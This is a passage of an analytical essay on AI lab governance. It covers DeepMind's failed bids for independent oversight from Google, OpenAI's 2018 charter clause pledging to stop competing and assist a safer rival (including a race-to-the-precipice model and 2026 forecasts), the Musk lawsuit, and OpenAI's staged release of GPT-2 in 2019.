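DeepMind was much more open about its medical work. In 2016 it started a health division under its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The division planned an app called Streams to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The app needed confidential patient records. Suleyman set up a panel of unpaid, independent reviewers who would be free to speak publicly, including the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement.

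One panel member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. Several people familiar with the event said he feared the panel was more for show than for oversight, and that he asked Suleyman to give its members the powers of non-executive directors. According to Hodson, Suleyman scoffed at the idea, though a DeepMind spokesperson did not recall this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought its members' freedom to speak made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged.

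In November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health team. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It told Hodson that no contracts had moved to Google yet, that they would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that the change didn't let Google use the data for other products. DeepMind may therefore have kept the substance of the promise about data, but DeepMind Health lost its independence, and the panel's members could only complain.

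In April 2019 Google disbanded the panel. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* notes that earlier that month Google had cancelled another outside body, its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, after people objected to some of its members.

The health panel had named members, regular meetings and permission to criticise, all of which the main ethics board lacked. But it did not have the legal power that the ethics board held, if Hodson's source was right. DeepMind never managed to combine that power with the panel's features in one body.

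### Project Mario

Mallaby describes a long effort, code-named "Project Mario", by DeepMind's leaders to win more independence. One plan was for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

A majority on such a board would be five, so DeepMind and Alphabet would each need the votes of two of the three independents to win. Control of the board would therefore depend on how the independents were chosen. If Alphabet could choose two of them, it would have a majority. If each company could veto the other's candidates, the seats might stay empty, and the remaining six members could split evenly. The board that met at SpaceX had shown how hard it was to find well-informed people with no stake in the outcome.

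The nine-member board also differs from the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement because its make-up is not tied to AGI. The founders had started with a clause that depended on a level of capability, but were now asking for a permanent division of power. This suggests that their fears did not lead them steadily toward capability gates. They seem to have concluded that a promise about the distant future was worth little unless they also had some control in the meantime.

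If Google refused, they planned to leave, backed by $5 billion in pledges from outside investors, including $1 billion from Hoffman. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, or roughly $360 million at that year's exchange rate. The pledges would have covered annual losses of that size for more than thirteen years.

In practice they wouldn't have lasted nearly as long. DeepMind lost £282 million even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million, and a new company would not have had that income. It would also have needed to buy computers. Whatever the contract said about Google taking DeepMind's technology, the founders probably could not have left with it.

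A plan to leave is a much stronger sign of conviction than a request for a committee, but a good negotiator would also prepare such a plan to get better terms from Google, whether or not he meant to use it.

DeepMind's leaders hoped to turn it into a "global interest company", which, as the name suggests, would have served the world's interests and not only its owner's. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), cited people familiar with the plans who said the founders sought a legal structure used by non-profit groups. The founders reportedly thought that a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

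In 2018 the talks got as far as a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the full contract. A term sheet is usually a basis for negotiation, and most of it isn't binding. This one provided for $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's loss in 2017 and three times the outside pledges in total.

Under the deal, Alphabet would have paid ever larger sums for research it could no longer fully direct, and its executives would have had to explain this to shareholders. Ruth Porat, its chief financial officer, was already known for cutting back subsidiaries that lost money, and some researchers privately wondered whether DeepMind would be "Porated".

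In late April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. Google had called them off. He said an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. In 2014 the founders had wanted a board that could restrain Google.

DeepMind's founders had asked for oversight before they sold the company, so a Slashdot commenter was unfair to say that they had sold their souls in 2014 and now wanted to be free again. They may have made a mistake by selling the whole company before settling the details of the oversight, because they had much less to bargain with afterward.

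### Hassabis's case against fixed rules

Hassabis has since become sceptical of settling such matters in advance. He thinks lines drawn years ahead will probably be "in the wrong places".

DeepMind's own history supports him. Legg's 2011 milestone was a machine that could carry its understanding from one game to another, a sensible guess for someone about to spend years teaching computers to play games. If the companies had written it into the sale contract, their lawyers would have been monitoring progress on video games while the most general systems came from training on text. Language models could soon write code and discuss biology without having passed Legg's test.

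But this is an argument against fixed thresholds, and most of what DeepMind asked for after 2015 wasn't a threshold. If nobody knows where to set thresholds, it makes sense to have a group that can decide when the time comes, and the nine-member board would have been such a group. Hassabis's verdict is therefore a reason to want an independent board, or at least not a reason to do without one. It works better as an objection to scaling policies, although the usual answer is that developers can revise the thresholds as they learn more.

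Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who has publicly criticised its record on governance, quotes Hassabis as saying that "safety isn't about governance structures". According to Kirsch, Hassabis decided to work on building trust with Google instead of continuing the negotiations. This approach has some appeal, because no contract can list every bad decision, and a chief executive who respects a scientist may listen to him on matters that would never reach a board. But Hassabis had lost the negotiation and still worked at DeepMind, so one would expect him to say this.

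Others attribute the failure entirely to Google's power. Google owned DeepMind and paid for its computers, and the talks ended when Google no longer wanted to negotiate. TIME similarly argues that only a few technology giants have the computing power to create AGI, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit. Google's power explains the end of the talks better than Hassabis's verdict does, because there is no sign that Google refused because it thought the founders had set their limits badly.

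Power doesn't explain everything, though. The original board collapsed soon after a meeting hosted by a future competitor, and Google may have been willing to continue it. Power also doesn't explain why the founders stayed when they had a plan and promises of money. They kept their leading position and gave up a say over how it would be used, evidently preferring to build AGI inside Google without independent oversight rather than try to build it elsewhere. Altman had reasoned similarly when he proposed OpenAI.

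By 2021, DeepMind's best-known founder had seen an AGI clause, an ethics board and a non-profit structure fail, and he eventually came to distrust rules written far in advance. That experience seems unlikely to have led directly to the company's scaling policy three years later, which relied on written thresholds. The first version of the policy did let the company choose many safeguards case by case, which is at least consistent with his view.

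### What became of the weapons condition

For several years the ban on military uses seemed more secure than any of the boards. In 2018, after staff protests, Google adopted AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance for the whole company, so DeepMind hardly needed its own condition. That year Hassabis and DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

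In February 2025 Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Two months later TIME wrote that the pledge from the sale "is no more" and that Google was selling the militaries of the United States and Israel services that included DeepMind's AI.

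In 2026 Google went further and signed an agreement that allows the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over the agreement, says it contains no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) lists a "very public fight with its own staff" over defence contracts among DeepMind's troubles that year.

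It is unclear whether Google legally breached the condition. The condition may have had an end date, or DeepMind may have agreed to drop it. It may also have covered only DeepMind's technology, which became hard to distinguish from Google's. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google had combined its AI research groups into one unit to avoid falling behind. After that, a rule about the use of "DeepMind's AI" could be read as covering nearly everything Google built or nothing in particular.

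The weapons condition was much clearer than the AGI clause. People could recognise a contract with a defence ministry without a test or definition of intelligence, and the subject was still important enough for hundreds of employees to object. Hassabis could say that the ban was an example of what he meant by lines in the wrong places, since a complete ban may have seemed obvious in 2014 and less so after a decade of wars and competition with China. If the ban had become too strict, an independent board could have approved exceptions. Instead, Google decided the matter itself, although it stood to be paid.

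Turner's account of his campaign shows what staff could do without such a board. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, which more than 250 DeepMind employees signed. He also proposed a review body that Dean might lead. As a last attempt, he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. They still had it when Google signed the agreement. More than 600 employees had also signed an open letter against it. According to Turner, Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed, which is very hard to reconcile with the post of February 2025.

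Turner is describing his own failed campaign, and Google may have had government assurances that he didn't know about. Even so, everything he tried depended on persuading a particular executive to use his personal influence. Hassabis had come to prefer that arrangement to formal oversight, but it works only as long as the right people have influence.

When Hassabis handed over leadership of DeepMind in August 2026, he also became Alphabet's chief scientist and said he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the unit, answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers feared the firewall between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying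 that London remains central and that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

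## OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, the year DeepMind's talks with Google got as far as a term sheet. OpenAI promised to limit its own conduct, whereas DeepMind's founders were trying to limit what their owner could do. Standing aside for a rival would mean giving up what OpenAI was founded to build, so the promise looks like strong evidence that its founders feared a careless race, though how strong depends on whether anyone could have held OpenAI to it.

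### The wording of the clause

In 2018, OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

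None of the founders' earlier proposals had included a number like this. The clause has a capability, a threshold and an action, which are three of the four parts of a capability-gated policy. It has no test, and one would be hard to add because the threshold is a forecast. A security firm can't measure a laboratory's chance of succeeding within two years the way it counts the practice networks a model breaks into. Two honest, well-informed people could put the same laboratory's chance at 20% and 70%.

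OpenAI didn't specify who would make the forecast. If its own staff made it, they would be deciding whether to end their own project, and they could always find reasons to think the rival had further to go. A rival that wanted OpenAI's computers and researchers would have the opposite bias. Outsiders would have less at stake, but they would know much less because laboratories keep their best unreleased work private.

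It is also unclear who would judge the rival's values. In 2018 the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help was DeepMind, but about seven months before the pledge, Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. If they still thought so, they wouldn't have considered DeepMind "value-aligned", and the pledge wouldn't have applied to it.

The words "before we do" are ambiguous when several laboratories are similarly close to building AGI. Suppose a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 55% chance. One could argue that OpenAI must stop competing because the rival is ahead, or that it can continue because it is also close, so the rival didn't get close first. If two careful rivals each had a 60% chance, OpenAI would have no rule for choosing which to help.

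Assistance could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over every computer OpenAI controls. OpenAI couldn't hand over its researchers, and some would resign or start another company. An agreement requires the rival's consent, so OpenAI could offer help on terms the rival was bound to refuse. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete. This might complicate a formal deal, but OpenAI could avoid much of the problem by stopping on its own.

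The charter gives nobody outside OpenAI a right to invoke the clause. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and a fiduciary must act in another's interest, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. A beneficiary can normally go to court to enforce that duty, but humanity can't, so in practice enforcement would fall to the state attorneys general who supervise charities.

The stop-and-assist clause also has no effect if OpenAI is in the lead. A capability gate, by contrast, would restrict the laboratory closest to AGI first, since that laboratory presumably has the most dangerous models. The charter contains only general commitments for the case where OpenAI leads, such as doing the research required to make AGI safe. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would be insufficient. It therefore planned to try to build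 AGI first, and to help a careful rival if one got ahead.

A second passage in the charter makes OpenAI's conduct depend on danger. OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" and make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. This made the reservation in Sutskever's 2016 email a public position, and OpenAI acted on it ten months later when it held back the largest version of GPT-2. But the passage is only a prediction about OpenAI's behaviour. It sets no threshold for withholding research, and OpenAI could cite it to justify keeping secrets for commercial reasons.

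### Why helping a rival might reduce the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already made a theoretical case for this kind of promise in *Racing to the Precipice*. They modelled a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

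A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is 10, skill can be worth up to ten points, while dropping every precaution gains a team only one.

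In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in AI, because laboratories know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. A team that reduces its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

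With three teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one third, so the risk of disaster is 67%. If one team drops out, the risk falls to 50%. If only one team remains, it has nobody to race and can take every precaution. The table gives the risk for other cases with *μ* = 1. "Full information" means that every team knows every team's capability.

| Teams | Enmity 1, no information | Enmity 1, full information | Enmity 0.5, no information | Enmity 0.5, full information |
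|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |

The stop-and-assist clause can only work if somebody knows roughly who is ahead, so full information is the more relevant case. Suppose three laboratories have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and there is full enmity between them. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so 0.2 is the highest safety level it can choose without being overtaken. If it chose 0.5, the second laboratory could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, and would prefer a 30% chance of its own success to seeing its rival win. If the leader chooses 0.2, the second laboratory would have to abandon all precautions just to draw level, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore wins with a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster.

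If the second laboratory stops competing, the leader is 0.7 ahead of its nearest remaining rival and the risk falls to 30%. If the second laboratory also helps raise the leader's capability to 1.0, the risk falls to 20%. If the last-place laboratory withdraws instead, the leader is still only 0.2 ahead and the risk stays at 80%, or falls to 70% if that laboratory gives the same amount of help. OpenAI's pledge would therefore reduce the risk most if OpenAI were the leader's closest rival.

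This argument assumes that the leader will use a bigger lead to take more precautions. A reckless leader might accept the help and be no more careful than before, which is a good reason for OpenAI to have limited the clause to "safety-conscious" projects. The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power. A single project with no competitors is safest in the model, but it's also what Sutskever and Brockman had warned Musk about. OpenAI promised in the same charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and it could keep both promises only if it was right about the winner's values.

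A further difficulty is that laboratories that trust each other have less need of the pledge, while those that distrust each other are unlikely to honour it. A laboratory that really considers its rival value-aligned should have low enmity (*e*) towards it. At *e* = 0.2, the leader in the example can take complete precautions with a lead of only 0.2, and nobody needs to withdraw. The pledge is most useful between these two cases, where a public promise might persuade a suspicious rival that it doesn't need to hurry. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the same model to a similar promise, in which developers agree in advance to share extremely large profits.

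Armstrong and his co-authors recommended encouraging teams to merge as the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. They also found that information increases the danger, as the table shows, which raises a concern about a clause that depends on estimating a rival's progress.

More recent theory gives a different answer about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. Both earn profits along the way but lose them for good if there is a disaster, which becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes a rising safety threshold. If the risk is low and the firms care little enough about the distant future, they race forever. Greater danger, faster progress on safety and more patience all make it easier for them to hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier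 AI* (2026) describes a two-firm model of this kind in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. This is plausible, since a firm that slows down only if its rival does needs to see whether the rival has slowed down.

The newer model gives some reason to make such a pledge early. Firms that recognise a great danger may hold back without a pledge, but firms that think the danger is small will race, and they may be wrong. A pledge made years earlier could help with these firms if it still binds them after they have persuaded themselves that the danger is small.

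### The trigger applied to forecasts from 2026

The trigger was distant in 2018, but by 2026 people with inside knowledge were making forecasts that came close to it. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a frontier model could train its own successor without human help at about 30% for 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. Anthropic is one of the laboratories that OpenAI might have to assist.

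Clark published these figures on 4 May 2026, so the two-year window ran to May 2028. He didn't give a figure for that month, but if the chance rises evenly through 2028, it reaches about 40% in early May, which would not have met the trigger. On 7 October 2026, the window runs to October 2028, when the same forecast gives a chance of about 53%. That meets the trigger, although Clark hasn't changed his mind and no laboratory has surprised him. On these assumptions, the trigger was first met around the start of September 2026.

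Clark was forecasting automated AI research, though, not AGI. He thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas but might not need to, because most AI research consists of scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. A system good at this work might still be a poor lawyer. If AGI came a year after automated AI research, the date of the even chance would move from September 2028 to September 2029, and the trigger would also be met a year later.

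His forecast also covers the whole industry, while the clause refers to a particular project. If the leading careful laboratory accounted for half of the total chance, its own chance of success by the end of 2028 would be 30%. Under that reading, OpenAI could keep competing even if it was fairly sure that somebody would succeed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a very different picture. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree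 before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039.

Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a 20% chance by 2039. This is rough, because it combines medians from two questions, but it puts the chance for the next two years far below half, at about 3% if spread evenly over the period. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so using their forecasts instead would hardly raise the estimate.

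From the experts' forecast, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, or less than 3 percentage points for each two-year window in between. If AGI still hadn't arrived in 2050, the chance for the following two years would be about 4%. No two-year window between now and 2065 comes close to an even chance on this forecast, even though the experts think AGI is likely this century. Forecasters whose estimates span decades would need dramatic new evidence to conclude that the trigger had been met. By then the rival might be so close to AGI that OpenAI would have little time to stop its work, negotiate an agreement and help.

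Sam Altman said in an August interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The clause applies to a rival's progress, not OpenAI's own. But if a careful rival was only a year behind OpenAI, it probably had a better-than-even chance of building AGI, by Altman's standard, within two years. OpenAI would then have to rely on the words "before we do" to keep competing.

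| Forecast | Event | Chance within two years | Trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model trains its successor | About 40% | No |
| Clark's figures applied in October 2026 | The same | About 53% | Yes, if one project accounts for nearly all of it |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | About 3% | No |
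| Altman, August 2026 | OpenAI has a system that he would call AGI | Above 50% | No, because OpenAI is not its own rival |

The charter's definition of AGI doesn't settle which forecast to use. It is easier to satisfy than the institute's definition because it covers "most" valuable work rather than every occupation. It may be harder in another respect, because much valuable work is physical. In 2023, OpenAI also described AGI more loosely as AI that is "generally smarter than humans".

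80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds similar problems with the definition of AGI used by Metaculus, a forecasting website. Because the definition includes a robotics requirement, a system that could do remote jobs might not meet it, but a system could also meet it without being able to do most of those jobs. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 33 superforecasters using that definition gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Many people brought their forecasts forward after ChatGPT's release.

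OpenAI could have avoided much of this by naming a panel of forecasters, a definition and the panel's reporting dates. The panel might well have been wrong, but OpenAI and its rivals would at least have known when the promise took effect.

### Who wanted the clause

The charter has no named author, and OpenAI described it as the result of two years of work with feedback from many people. The best evidence about who wanted the clause became public in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) lists Sutskever and Dario Amodei among the OpenAI staff who had compiled the memos behind the investigation.

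According to Tech Brew, the magazine had more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. They show him arguing for a "merge and assist" clause in the charter. Under the clause, if another company came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing with that company and donate its resources to it.

This is the most direct connection so far between an early commitment and the later scaling policies, because Amodei's company published the first of those policies. It shows that, about five years before the 2023 surge, he wanted a rule under which progress towards AGI would force a laboratory to change course. But the clause and a scaling policy require quite different things of a developer, and the notes don't establish that he saw the clause as an early version of such a policy.

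"Merge" is also a stronger word than any in the published clause, because a merged laboratory can't easily resume the race, while one that has only promised assistance can reduce its help at any time. Armstrong and his co-authors had also recommended merging. Amodei may have known their paper or reached the idea himself, since it's a fairly obvious answer to the problem of a race.

Amodei now runs a competitor of OpenAI, and in the same notes he wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", so he wasn't a neutral observer. But he apparently wrote the notes when he had no company to promote, and he would have had little reason to invent a preference for a clause that OpenAI had already published. The account is probably right about what he wanted, though it doesn't show how much the other founders cared about the clause.

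They also had self-interested reasons to accept such a clause. In January 2018, three months before the charter appeared, Brockman had called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool, and promising to stand aside for a better project was a good way to claim it. The promise also required almost no sacrifice at the time, because OpenAI was a non-profit with no large outside investor and most people thought AGI was decades away.

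### The clause meets investors

The pledge became harder to keep in 2019, when OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. The non-profit kept control of the company, and Microsoft invested in it. Tech Brew reports that the merge-and-assist clause was Amodei's top safety demand during the deal. The charter already contained a version of the clause, so he presumably wanted to keep the investment from weakening it. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

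If this account is right, the veto badly weakened the clause. In 2019, the rival OpenAI was most likely to assist was still DeepMind, which belonged to Google. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's permission to give resources Microsoft had just paid for to one of Microsoft's largest competitors. The veto may have covered only a merger, in which case OpenAI could still have stopped training models or shared its safety research. But it would have lost the option Amodei wanted most, and readers of the charter had no way to know about the veto.

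OpenAI presented the cap as a safeguard. In February 2023, Altman wrote that limiting investors' returns meant the company wouldn't be tempted to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophic. He added that the non-profit could override investors' interests and even cancel OpenAI's obligations to them if safety required it.

The cap on investors' returns weakened the incentive to race only for profits above it. An investor whose return was still far below the cap would lose as much if OpenAI stopped as an investor in an ordinary company would. The cap therefore offered the least protection in the early years, when OpenAI needed money most. The non-profit's power to override the investors who were paying for the computers was more useful in principle, if its board was willing to use it.

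In the same essay, published by OpenAI, Altman reaffirmed the clause, describing it as a commitment to help other organisations "advance safety" instead of racing with them late in AGI development. This is milder than the charter, since a company can help a competitor with safety without giving up its own attempt to build AGI. But he also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model, and said the leading projects might need to agree to slow down at critical points. Unlike the stop-and-assist clause, these proposals would apply to the leader as well as to the laboratories behind it.

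### The 2026 principles and the charter's present status

OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit and removing the cap on returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose consent OpenAI needed, obtained 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had to adopt the charter as the principles by which the new company would carry out its mission.

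Six months later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them contains the stop-and-assist clause. The closest passage describes periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Unlike the clause, this passage could apply when OpenAI is ahead. But it does not specify what would trigger it, and it requires OpenAI to cooperate without requiring it to stop competing.

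Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. He didn't mention the clause or explain its absence. In a June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work.

OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter. A copy of the charter page from 24 June 2026 still contained the clause, and Not For Private Gain found it there in early September. The clause therefore seems to be formally in force, although OpenAI has indicated little publicly about how it regards the clause. Insiders told *The New Yorker* that the charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

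The agreements with the attorneys general make the clause somewhat harder to delete, but they may not make it easier to enforce. Not For Private Gain lists this concession as a duty to publish the charter, which is much weaker than a duty to follow it. The coalition asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report on its mission, due soon, whether it is still committed to the clause and what it has done to prepare.

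Other concessions may matter more. The non-profit must approve any sale or merger of the company's material assets, so it would have a say in a serious attempt to help a rival. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether it covers abandoning a race. If it does, the directors couldn't refuse to abandon one merely because it would ruin the investors.

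The non-profit's safety and security committee also has real powers. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. But asking for a delay is a much smaller step than giving the company's computers to a competitor. All of the non-profit's ten directors except Kolter also sit on the company's board. It is unclear whether Microsoft's reported veto survived the restructuring.

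OpenAI has much more to lose by honouring the clause than it did in 2018. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) gave its valuation as $852 billion. Much of that value depends on investors' belief that OpenAI will stay among the leaders, and would presumably disappear if they expected it to honour the clause at any moment. It is therefore easy to understand why Altman doesn't mention the clause in his principles, whether or not he still believes in it.

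### The Musk trial

Kolter testified in the lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused them of stealing a charity by turning it into a business. The trial might have established which of OpenAI's founding promises a court could enforce.

*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes on 18 May to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely" (Engadget, *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*). For the same reason, the jury rejected his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

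OpenAI's lawyers had argued that its mission was unchanged and that Musk's donations came without a promise that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. The jury didn't have to rule on those arguments. The case also wasn't about the stop-and-assist clause, so the verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI has kept to the charter or whether the charter is binding. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust part of the case concerning OpenAI and Microsoft was still unresolved in May.

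The grounds for the dismissal suggest that time limits could be a problem for anyone trying to enforce the clause. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known enough by 2021. The date of a breach would be much harder to establish for the stop-and-assist clause, because it would depend on when a rival's chance of success passed 50%, and OpenAI never agreed on who would judge this.

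## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, within ten months of publishing its charter, OpenAI acted on the passage about publishing less by announcing GPT-2 without releasing the full model. Over the next nine months it released GPT-2 in four sizes while researchers studied how people might misuse it. None of the earlier commitments had led anyone to hold back a working system because of its capabilities, so the staged release is the first practical evidence of whether OpenAI's caution resembled a capability gate.

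### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

The samples in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) stayed coherent for a page or more, though GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which means training it further on that narrower set of texts, and it then wrote new reviews with a chosen star rating.

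OpenAI named four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. People already did all of these by hand, so the worry was mainly that GPT-2 would make them cheaper. OpenAI didn't claim in the announcement that GPT-2 was close to AGI or could threaten humanity, so its decision to withhold the model is only indirect evidence of the fears Altman and Legg had expressed.

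OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew some researchers could reproduce the results, but hoped a delay would leave time to discuss them.

### The four releases

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had revised its position in May, when it began to call the plan a "staged release". OpenAI later explained that it had miscounted the parameters, which is why older accounts often give lower figures for the smaller models.

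| Month in 2019 | Parameters | First reported as | Stated reasons for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Researchers could experiment with a much smaller model |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Much lower risk of misuse than the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | Minimal evidence of misuse, useful applications, and work with partners and other researchers |
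| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, little gain in credibility over the previous model, and a wish to complete a test case |

OpenAI changed its point of comparison between releases. In May it compared the 355-million model with the full model, which it considered much riskier. In November it compared the full model with the 774-million model, whose output readers found almost as convincing. Both comparisons favoured release. A developer that can choose its comparison each time could release a series of increasingly dangerous models, as long as each was only slightly more dangerous than the last.

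### How convincing readers found the text

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to its larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the standard agreement and presents the groups' findings. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The partners were therefore less independent than ordinary academic critics.

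Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early experiment, a person picked the best few of the model's attempts. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A propagandist with a small staff could realistically make the same kind of selection, but it hides how often the model fails.

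Kreps and McCain then tested stories without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, each continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on scales from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to a 1-to-10 scale.

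The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. If the rescaling subtracted 2 from the total, the full model's stories got just under 3 out of 4 on a typical question. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, and doubling the size again added only 0.19, which was not statistically significant.

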